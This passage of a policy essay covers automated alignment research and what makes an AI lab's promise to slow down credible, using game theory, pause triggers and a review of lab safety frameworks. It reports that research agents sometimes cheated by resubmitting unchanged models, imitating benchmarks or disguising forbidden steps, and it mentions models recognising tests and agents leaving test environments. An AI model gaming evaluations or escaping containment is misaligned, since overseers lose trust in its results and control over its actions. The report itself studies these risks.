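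The agents made progress on all ten failures, and in every case their top method also improved the model on another benchmark they had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly persisted in Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

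For comparison, the team paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years of experience in the field, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of the failures. The best automated method overtook the best human idea on all seven failures the humans covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the humans earned $150 an hour. But the agents had large advantages. They could test and revise their methods, which the humans could not, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a direct comparison. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human's idea.

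In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it had raised the model's score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working directly towards the audit that the team used to measure the result, while Anthropic's full training has to cover many other failures.

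### Existing models or stronger ones

The study is good evidence that safety research can advance with models that labs have already built. If Anthropic had stopped all capability work in August, the same agents could have kept testing methods for as long as the company paid for chips. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 by late September, so the work did not depend on the company's best model for long. Most of the models the agents fixed were tiny compared with frontier models.

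It also supports Amodei's view that the level of capability matters. Nobody could have run this experiment in 2023, when models could not work as agents for hours at a time. Capability growth up to 2026 gave safety researchers a new tool.

The experiment wasn't designed to show whether further growth would help as much. Chen and colleagues did not give the same task to weaker and stronger agents, so they can't say how quickly the agents' results improve with capability. The test with Sonnet 5 suggests that a model can help align one slightly stronger than itself. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index, and a lab undergoing rapid recursive self-improvement would have to bridge much larger gaps.

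The bigger limitation is that all ten failures came with benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) argues that much of alignment research has no clear test of success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Agents under pressure to satisfy reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people. The result could be a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, even if no agent meant to deceive anyone. On this view, a stronger researcher might still be wrong but argue more persuasively. The paper concludes that labs must first train agents to do such work reliably, which is itself a research problem.

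Chen's agents sometimes cheated, even on tasks with clear scores. A second monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden step. None of the flagged attempts became a method that the team reported. The team notes that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could be harder to catch.

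They also expect safety research to slow down relative to capability research as the failures get harder. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour. A failure that appears only after days of independent work needs much longer experiments, and more intelligence does little to shorten them. This is a reason to value the calendar time a slowdown provides more than a faster researcher.

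The study also doesn't show whether safety methods raise capabilities. The team disqualified methods that made a model worse at mathematics or general knowledge, but a method that made it better would have passed. They already had nearly everything they needed to measure capability externalities, and publishing both the gains and the losses for all 1,601 methods would be an easy first step.

To test whether safety progress depends on stronger models, a lab could have several generations of its models work on the same failures, with the same chips and hours, and compare the results. It should include some failures that have no benchmark, with human experts checking the answers slowly and independently. If an older model keeps making progress month after month, a slowdown would allow real safety work. If its progress soon levels off and resumes only when a newer model takes over, the extra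 time would help much less. Anthropic could try this during its pretraining delay, which Mathur reports it intends to use to improve alignment and protect its models from theft. Six weeks would allow about 20 consecutive 48-hour runs.

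## What a believable commitment to slow down would contain

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time only if labs carry it out, and outsiders often have to judge a lab's promise before they can see whether the lab keeps it. When four industry leaders endorsed a slower pace on 12 September 2026, their statements were not binding. A lab that meant to race could have used the same words as one that meant to hold back. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, in which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) condenses its 2023 study, states that "talk is cheap". Outsiders need a credible commitment, which is a promise they have reason to believe because breaking it would be visible and would leave the lab worse off than keeping it.

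### Promises that cost something

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), showed how people can make a claim believable by giving up some of their freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to think he will pay no more than $16,000. His word alone doesn't prove this, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and a seller who knows about the bet has to believe him.

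Schelling saw that the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The buyer could stake his reputation instead of money, but that works only if other people can learn both what he promised and what he finally paid. Similarly, a lab can stake its reputation on a slowdown only if outsiders can see what it is training.

The people who rely on a promise also need some way to enforce it. Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from the legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend them money or sign a contract with them without it. Similarly, a lab's promise to slow down becomes more valuable if an evaluator or a customer can sue the lab for breaking it.

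James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a country's leaders can show that they mean what they say. They can tie their hands, so that they suffer later if they fail to follow through, usually because voters punish them. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. He acknowledges that the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not hold in every real case.

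Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* added installment costs and reducible costs, and CSET applied all four kinds of costly signal to AI. The last column gives hypothetical examples for a lab that wants to show it will slow down.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example in AI | A version for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | A public pledge that names the training run the lab will postpone |
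| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | A delay the lab has already served |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing checks on AI systems | Five years of fees for resident inspectors |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by how it acts | Investment in more interpretable models | A deposit the lab gets back if it keeps its promise |

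Quek found in experiments that all four kinds of cost can make a message more credible when they are high, and that reducible costs can do so even when they are low. This makes a deposit look attractive, but Quek was studying international relations, and CSET warns that companies may think about such costs differently from governments.

### A game between two labs

A simple game with invented payoffs shows why goodwill may not be enough. Two labs each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell, the first number is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

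| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both labs prefer slowing together (a payoff of 3 each) to racing together (1 each). But if Lab B slows, Lab A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for Lab A whatever Lab B does. The same is true for Lab B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both labs race and get 1 each.

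Now suppose a lab that races incurs a penalty *P* if outsiders detect it, which happens with probability *q*. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *qP* on average. Slowing together is stable if this is less than 3, which means *qP* must be greater than 1. The penalty has to be more than 2 if outsiders catch half of all violations, and more than 10 if they catch one in ten. A lab can therefore make its promise more believable by making violations easier for outsiders to detect or by agreeing to a larger penalty.

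The effect of the penalty also depends on when it applies. If a lab is penalized for racing even when its rival races too, the same condition makes slowing the better choice whatever the rival does, since 1 − *qP* is then less than 0. But if the lab is penalized only when its rival has slowed down, both labs racing remains a stable outcome, as does both slowing. The labs could then keep their promise once both had started slowing, but neither would want to start first.

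Schelling mentions that competing companies sometimes exchange shares to reduce the incentive to cheat. In this game, each lab would need to own more than a quarter of the other. At exactly a quarter, a lab that races alone keeps three-quarters of its payoff of 4, which is 3, the same as it would get by slowing. Competition authorities would probably object to such an exchange between frontier labs.

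The game changes if racing alone is worth only 2:

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A now does better by slowing if Lab B slows, because 3 is more than 2, but it still races if Lab B races. Both labs can stay slow without a penalty, but each has to be confident enough that the other will slow. If Lab A thinks Lab B will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is more than one-half. Game theorists call this an assurance game because reassurance alone can be enough to make both labs slow.

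A lab's leaders might value racing alone at 2 rather than 4 because they fear that a more powerful model would harm them too, or because staff would leave a company that raced while others slowed down. Convincing evidence of danger can therefore partly replace a penalty. Someone who puts the risk at zero, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang does for the period to 2030, has no such reason to value racing less.

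It is hard to tell which game labs are in from what they say, because a lab in either game would like its rival to slow down and would say so. The games differ in whether the lab also slows down once its rival has, which outsiders learn only afterwards. The labs may also have different payoffs. If Lab A would slow down with a trustworthy partner but Lab B would always race, Lab A should race too, so reassurance can replace a penalty only if it would work on both labs.

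### What a delay can prove

A lab can also try to show that it is serious about slowing down by delaying its own work. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to a lab, perhaps because its rivals will then slow down too. A serious lab loses 1 for each week of delay, while a bluffing lab loses 2 because it plans to use every week to get ahead.

A delay of *D* weeks gives the serious lab a net gain of 10 − *D* and the bluffer a net gain of 10 − 2*D*. The serious lab is willing to wait up to 10 weeks, but the bluffer loses overall if it waits more than 5. Any delay of more than 5 and at most 10 weeks therefore distinguishes the two. With a 6-week delay, for example, the serious lab gains 4 and the bluffer loses 2. A 4-week delay doesn't distinguish them, because both would accept it.

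The result depends on the bluffer losing more from delay than the serious lab does. If both labs lose 1 for each week of delay, the bluffer will copy any delay the serious lab will accept. A lab whose new chips are late loses almost nothing by announcing that it will wait for them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists this problem as "fakeability", meaning how easily someone can send the signal without doing what it stands for. Outsiders who want to learn from a delay should therefore ask what the lab could have trained in that time.

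The example also assumes that both labs place the same value on being believed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which studies how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, explains why a bluffer may value it more. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it can exploit its advantage later. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept. Suppose that being believed is worth 25 to the bluffing lab, which plans to race while its rivals wait. It would now accept a delay of up to 12.5 weeks, while the serious lab would still accept at most 10, so no length of delay would show that a lab is serious.

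Patell and Guest describe two further problems. The first is the power shift. A cost that is large today may be trivial to an actor that AI has made much richer or stronger. A $1 billion deposit might restrain a lab this year but not when it expects its next model to earn many times that amount. The second is the type shift, in which intentions change. The leaders who made a promise may leave, or may want different things once they are close to great power, so a lab's delay in 2026 is weak evidence about what its next chief executive will do in 2028.

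They consider deposits more promising than sunk costs, because a lab loses a deposit only if it breaks its promise. The strongest option they describe is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible. A lab could approximate this guarantee by leasing the chips for its next training run to other customers for six months under a contract it cannot cancel, provided that it has no spare chips and the customers are not training a frontier model.

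Reassurance does not have to be complete. Patell and Guest point out that if a rival doubts that the other side can gain a decisive advantage, even a modest increase in confidence might prevent a conflict. Similarly, a lab in the assurance game only needs to think that its rival is more likely than not to slow down.

### The parts of a commitment

A believable commitment to slow down has eight parts, and a weak version of any one can make the others ineffective. The wordings below are invented.

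| Part | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "If the risks become unacceptable" | "If one of our agents leaves its test environment without permission" |
| Action | "We will proceed more carefully" | "We will stop pretraining" |
| Duration | "As long as necessary" | "At least 60 days" |
| Condition for resuming | "When we are confident in our safeguards" | "When our monitor catches 95 of 100 planted attacks" |
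| Person who decides | "Senior leadership" | A named executive who can order the halt alone |
| Outside checker | "We will consult experts" | An evaluator who can see the training records and publish a dissent |
| Penalty | None | A deposit the lab forfeits |
| Rule for amendment | "We may update this policy" | "Weaker terms take effect a year after we announce them" |

The stronger wordings follow Schelling's advice that threats should leave as little room as possible for judgement and refer to visible acts rather than intentions. This can mean drawing a somewhat arbitrary line, such as punishing people for carrying weapons rather than for using them.

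He also described a promise that failed because it lacked a baseline. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. It had not decided how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut any country's aid. A lab that promises to move "more slowly than we otherwise would have" has the same problem.

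The more precise a commitment is, the harder it is to adjust. felipecalerof wants limits that people can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in, since nobody knows in advance which level of capability will matter most. But a lab with that freedom can also loosen a limit when it becomes inconvenient. One compromise is to publish the limit together with the rule for adjusting it. For example, a lab could raise its cap on research computing by 5% each quarter, except in quarters when it fails a safety test.

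If a lab commits only to a fixed end date, it can wait out the halt without fixing anything, and if it commits only to a condition for resuming, it can declare the problem solved right away. Requiring both is safer, provided the lab can meet the condition. If it can't, it will eventually have to break its promise or close.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful source on who decides. They want labs to state publicly who can reject an AI decision and who is accountable for approving it. In their view, a good answer includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. If the lab has never tested that power, it should say so. They also want the lab to record, before it acts, who supplied the evidence and who objected.

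A commitment should make it easier to stop work than to restart it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite rocket launches, in which a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown, and Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished. A lab could let any of several people order a halt and make one of them personally responsible for ending it.

Under the proposal, an outside supervisor would evaluate the labs, warn of problems, and have the power to stop certain actions. All the participating labs would pay into a common fund, so that no lab could cut off the supervisor's funding. But the power to stop actions is of little use if the supervisor never uses it. The proposal cites Switzerland's financial regulator, which had raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

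For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask labs only to publish these arrangements and do not require anyone to slow down. They expect binding contracts and laws to come later. In the first game, publication makes detection more likely but adds no penalty beyond embarrassment, so *qP* could stay close to zero. In the assurance game, publication alone might be enough.

A believable commitment would include a rule for amending it. A lab's future leaders will sometimes have good reasons to change the commitment, and a ban on changes would tempt them to ignore it altogether. A long notice period would let them correct mistakes while giving rivals and governments time to respond, though changes that improve safety could take effect immediately.

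### Choosing a trigger

The trigger determines when the rest of the commitment takes effect. A lab can base the trigger on a capability test, the speed of its research, an incident, missing safeguards or its rivals' behaviour.

**Capability tests.** Holden Karnofsky has popularised the term "if-then commitments" for promises that if a model can do something dangerous, then certain protections must be in place, with the lab delaying its work if they are not ready. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* extends the idea to several labs. As Lawfare summarises the scheme, it works like this:

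1. Labs test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the danger and reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance.

The third step makes honesty less of a disadvantage, because a lab that reports a failure no longer has to wait while its rivals continue. It could also be abused, since a lab that has fallen behind might be willing to fail a test if that also stopped the leader. The antitrust risk also depends on how binding the scheme is.

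Tests can reveal a danger before any harm occurs, but their reliability depends on the tasks they contain and the effort testers make. A lab that fears the result may give the model poor tools or test it on tasks that are slightly too hard. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently. A capability trigger therefore needs an outsider to choose some of the tasks and check that the testers made a serious attempt.

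**Research speed.** A lab can also track how much AI is speeding up its own research. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress...* (2025), from the research group Forethought, sets the danger level at AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress mostly means needing less computing power to reach the same capability. If a lab used to halve its computing needs every 12 months, at triple speed it would halve them every 4 months, an eightfold reduction in a year.

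Forethought wants labs to act before then, and proposes two warning signs. The first is three years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in 18 months or less, when AI is plausibly the cause. A lab that used to halve its needs each year would meet this threshold by cutting them eightfold in 18 months. The second is a year's worth of progress in 6 months or less, when AI is very likely the cause. The lab would check for both signs every two months and pause if either appeared, unless it already had strong protections, including security that could withstand a hostile state and outside approval for major decisions.

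The first sign measures only past progress, so it detects a sudden acceleration late. Suppose progress jumps overnight from normal speed to triple speed. The 18-month measure reaches three years' worth of progress only after 9 months, by which time the lab has made 27 months' worth of progress at the dangerous speed. The 6-month version takes 3 months. Forethought recognises this problem, and its second warning sign is a test of whether AI can do research tasks by itself. If a model could not do five out of ten such tasks, for example, the lab might argue that a sudden acceleration was very unlikely.

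A trigger based on research speed might be close to firing at Anthropic, given METR's estimate that the company's pace has nearly doubled. That estimate may not match Forethought's measure, which counts only software progress against a 2020–23 baseline. A lab using this trigger would need to publish its baseline before it knew whether the result would be convenient.

**Incidents.** People can usually understand an incident without agreeing on a theory of AI risk. But by then something has already gone wrong, so the trigger should be a near miss rather than serious harm. Following Schelling's point about weapons, a lab could promise to stop when an agent escapes its test environment, even if it does no damage.

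A lab's promise to stop after an incident means little unless the lab also searches its records for incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to scan about 141,000 records of past tests, and it found three cases of its own and later a fourth.

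A commitment based on missing safeguards requires the lab to stop unless it can show that it is ready, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. If building takes 4 months and review takes 6, a team that can review only one finished model at a time will fall another 2 months behind with each generation.

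Rosenbacke and colleagues think a lab should stop if reviewers haven't finished the work required before the next step by a separate rule, published in advance. Checking that takes longer than building doesn't trigger a stop by itself, and a long review isn't necessarily a good one. The researchers expect labs to manipulate both the timing and the rule. A lab could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it leaves out whatever nobody understands. They therefore want a supervisor to keep the clocks and the raw records.

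**Rivals' conduct.** A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down if named rivals verifiably do the same. It protects a lab from slowing down alone and getting 0 in the first game. In Schelling's analysis, one binding promise can be enough if the labs act in turn. If Lab B binds itself to copy Lab A, then Lab A can choose between both labs slowing down, which gives it 3, and both racing, which gives it 1. If the labs must act at the same time, both need to make binding promises.

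Conditional promises can also fail if each lab will slow down only after the other has started, because neither will ever start. The labs could solve this by giving their signed promises to a third party, who puts them all into effect on the same day once every named lab has signed.

The labs can begin with small steps if they don't trust each other. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to cheat, but if they take turns making small payments, neither risks much at any point. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes something similar for model releases. Labs would first delay a release by two weeks, then lengthen the required gap after each release until it reached a limit such as 12 weeks. If one lab cheated, the others could shorten their gaps. Release dates are public,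 so the delays would be easy to check, but the labs could keep training and using more powerful models internally.

Small steps work because a lab that cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. Suppose the labs play the first game every month, and each slows down until the other races. A lab that races alone gets 4 instead of 3 in the first month, but both labs race after that, so it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later month. If the chance of another month is always above one in three, the lab does better by continuing to slow down. The power shift could ruin this calculation, because a lab has little reason to care about later months if one month's lead might settle the whole contest.

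Labs may also want a way out of a commitment if a rival races ahead. Forethought would let a lab exceed its speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception is reasonable in principle, but nearly every lab thinks its rivals are less careful than it is, so someone other than the lab should decide whether the exception applies. The exception should let the lab match the rival's pace but not exceed it.

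No single trigger is enough, but a research-speed trigger and an incident trigger work well together. The first can fire before anything has gone wrong, and the second doesn't depend on a disputed measurement. Work can then resume once the required safeguards are in place.

### A model commitment

An imaginary lab might combine these parts as follows:

> From 1 January 2027, the lab will measure its software progress every two months. If it makes as much progress within six months as it averaged per year in 2020–23, or if one of its AI agents enters an outside computer without permission, Jane Doe, head of safety, will stop all frontier training within 48 hours and halve the computing power used for capability research. The halt will last at least 60 days and will not end until the outside evaluator confirms that the lab has passed the tests in Annex A. The evaluator may order a halt if Doe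 does not. The lab has deposited $2 billion with a trustee, who will give it to charity if an arbitrator finds a breach. The lab must give a year's notice before weakening these terms.

This is much firmer than a promise to be careful, but a determined lab could still evade it.

A lab could exaggerate how fast it progressed in 2020–23, which would raise its baseline and let it go faster now without setting off the trigger. The evaluator should therefore approve a baseline figure before the commitment begins. A lab that did not exist for all of those years could use an industry average.

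The 48-hour deadline also has no defined starting point. If the clock starts when managers agree that an incident has happened, they can take two months to agree. It should start when the lab's records first show the intrusion, and the lab should be required to search those records every week. A lab that doesn't search would then be in breach even if it didn't know about the intrusion.

The lab could evade limits on "frontier training" and "capability research" by calling a training run a product update, moving it to a subsidiary, or describing the research as safety work. It could also use more computing than it needs just before a halt, so that half of the total would still be plenty. The commitment should cover affiliated companies, define training runs by the computing they use, and cut all research computing to half its average over the previous six months. The evaluator could then exempt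 genuine safety projects one at a time.

The tests in Annex A might be easy, and the lab might be able to dismiss an evaluator who marks them strictly. An independent body should choose the tests and the arbitrator, and appoint the evaluator for a fixed term.

Whether $2 billion is enough depends on what the lab could gain by breaking its promise. If the gain is $5 billion and the chance of being caught is 80%, the deposit has to be more than $6.25 billion. A company that had raised as much as Anthropic did when it went public could forfeit $2 billion and continue. A deposit set as a share of the lab's value would keep up better as the lab grew. The trustee must also have no power to return the money early, or the lab could negotiate a release, as Schelling's house seller might.

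With a one-year notice period, the lab could announce weaker terms on the first day and be free of the original promise by January 2028. Requiring the evaluator's consent to weaker terms would prevent this, but would also let the evaluator veto sensible corrections. At the least, no weaker terms should take effect during a halt.

Finally, the commitment does not mention rivals. The lab would have to stop even if a less careful competitor was about to overtake it, which is when its leaders would be most tempted to pay the penalty and carry on. The lab could add an exception that applies only if the evaluator finds that a named rival is training a more capable model without comparable safeguards. But the evaluator would then need to know what that rival was doing, and the rival has not agreed to be inspected.

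## What laboratories have promised and what they did

AI laboratories have rarely included a measurable trigger, an outside checker or a penalty in their pledges to stop or slow down, and they have since weakened several of those pledges.

### OpenAI's early pledges

The oldest pledge is a clause in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. OpenAI worried that the final stage of AI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

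The trigger for OpenAI's Charter commitment to help a rival includes a number, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival is careful enough and how likely it is to succeed. The Charter sets no penalty for getting this wrong. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for this help, but OpenAI is still competing with it. In its November 2026 essay, OpenAI wrote that developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while agreeing on common standards. OpenAI wants many companies to succeed, whereas the Charter clause assumes that one project will pull ahead and that the others should help it.

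In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give a new "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The promise was to support safety research, though keeping it would also have left fewer chips for capability research. Because the promise covered only computing power already secured, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If a lab's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of what it has today is only 1.25% of what it will have in four years.

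OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never delivered the fifth of its computing power it had promised. OpenAI had not said how much the team should receive each year, so outsiders could not notice a shortfall until insiders complained.

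### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety standards of American laboratories. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, an ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than a web search, while an ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make one.

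Each level required its own safeguards. The original wording required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pledge covered deployment as well as development, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The policy faced a small test in February 2025. Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae reports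 that Amodei called the decision "painful".

Here a pledge worked as intended, on a small scale. Anthropic had described the danger in advance, and staff could cite a written policy when they warned about it. But the delay lasted only days, and the chief executive made the decision himself.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers, although it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these filters. The harder part of the pledge, pausing training, seems never to have been triggered. When the company later explained why it was dropping that part, it said that a situation in which one developer paused alone while others carried on had "not yet arisen".

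By May 2025, the policy also included an exception to the pledge. If a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

### The Seoul commitments

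At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company was to set its own thresholds, so the strength of its promise depended on which ones it chose.

Twelve companies later published a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Six others had committed to publish one but had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

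OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, commits the company to "halt further development" at critical capability levels. The company would cross the framework's threshold for research speed if AI let it make a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it was a year earlier, which is well short of this threshold.

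The same framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly announce the adjustment. The company's leadership makes the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

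Google DeepMind loosened the terms of its framework in 2025. Version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that substantially sped up AI research, with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 compares the speed only with "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and added a clause that lets it consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to deploy a model.

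Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters it lists. If another developer's model already makes the same attack possible, the promise does not apply.

xAI (now SpaceXAI) says that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A draft from February 2025 had included specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded them, and in August it published a final version without them. Stelling and colleagues can't tell from the documents why xAI made the change. They note that companies which revise their frameworks without giving reasons make it hard for outsiders to distinguish learning from backsliding. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to publish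 its test results.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all tied their promises in some way to what other companies do. A lab has a reasonable motive for this, since a fixed limit can put it at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger from other companies. But one careless release could allow several companies to lower their standards at once, and each company that did so would give the others another reason to do the same. Each company also judges for itself whether the conditions for lowering its standards have been met.

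### How twelve frameworks scored on halting

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the risk-management group SaferAI, graded all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They based their 65 criteria on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored three of the four sections, another scored the governance section, and two more checked the results for consistency. Each criterion received 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and phrases such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

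One criterion was whether the company had a clear policy of pausing development for as long as it could not meet its own safety requirements.

| Score for halting | Companies, with their overall scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), Meta (21%), xAI (16%) |
| 25% | G42 (24%), Microsoft (18%), Amazon (18%), NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%) |
| 10% | Google DeepMind (20%), Naver (10%) |
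| 0% | Cohere (8%) |

No company scored above 50%, which on this scale means a structured approach with important gaps. Anthropic promised to pause training of more capable models but used weaker language about models it had already deployed. OpenAI did not address withdrawing a deployed model. xAI's 50% looks generous, because its promise depends on the word "may" and the researchers themselves call it "heavily hedged".

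The overall scores are a poor guide to whether a lab would stop, because the halting criterion made up only 3.25% of the total (found by multiplying the weights). A company could score well by describing its security and committees. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

The graders assessed what companies wrote and took it at face value. A lab with a detailed document would score well even if it ignored the document, and a careful lab would score badly if its document was vague. The graders also didn't judge whether thresholds were set at the right level, so a firm promise to stop at a level no model will reach for ten years could earn high marks.

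California can now fine a lab for breaking such a promise. A state law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised when it went public, and the risk of a fine also gives labs a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law, and Stelling and colleagues considered that document less comprehensive than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that labs will submit one framework for the law and keep another "for real".

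### Anthropic drops the pause

Anthropic's score was out of date within three months. On 24 February 2026, the company published and put into effect version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer contained the promise to pause. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

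Anthropic replaced the pledge with three things. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but says the goals are not "hard commitments". It issues a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. It also promises to follow its own recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

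Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests do not prove that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.
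- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clearer. Instead, they gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards no company can build alone.** The research organisation RAND describes a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".
- **Competition.** If one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

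An Anthropic executive put the last reason more bluntly in an interview with TIME, saying he saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

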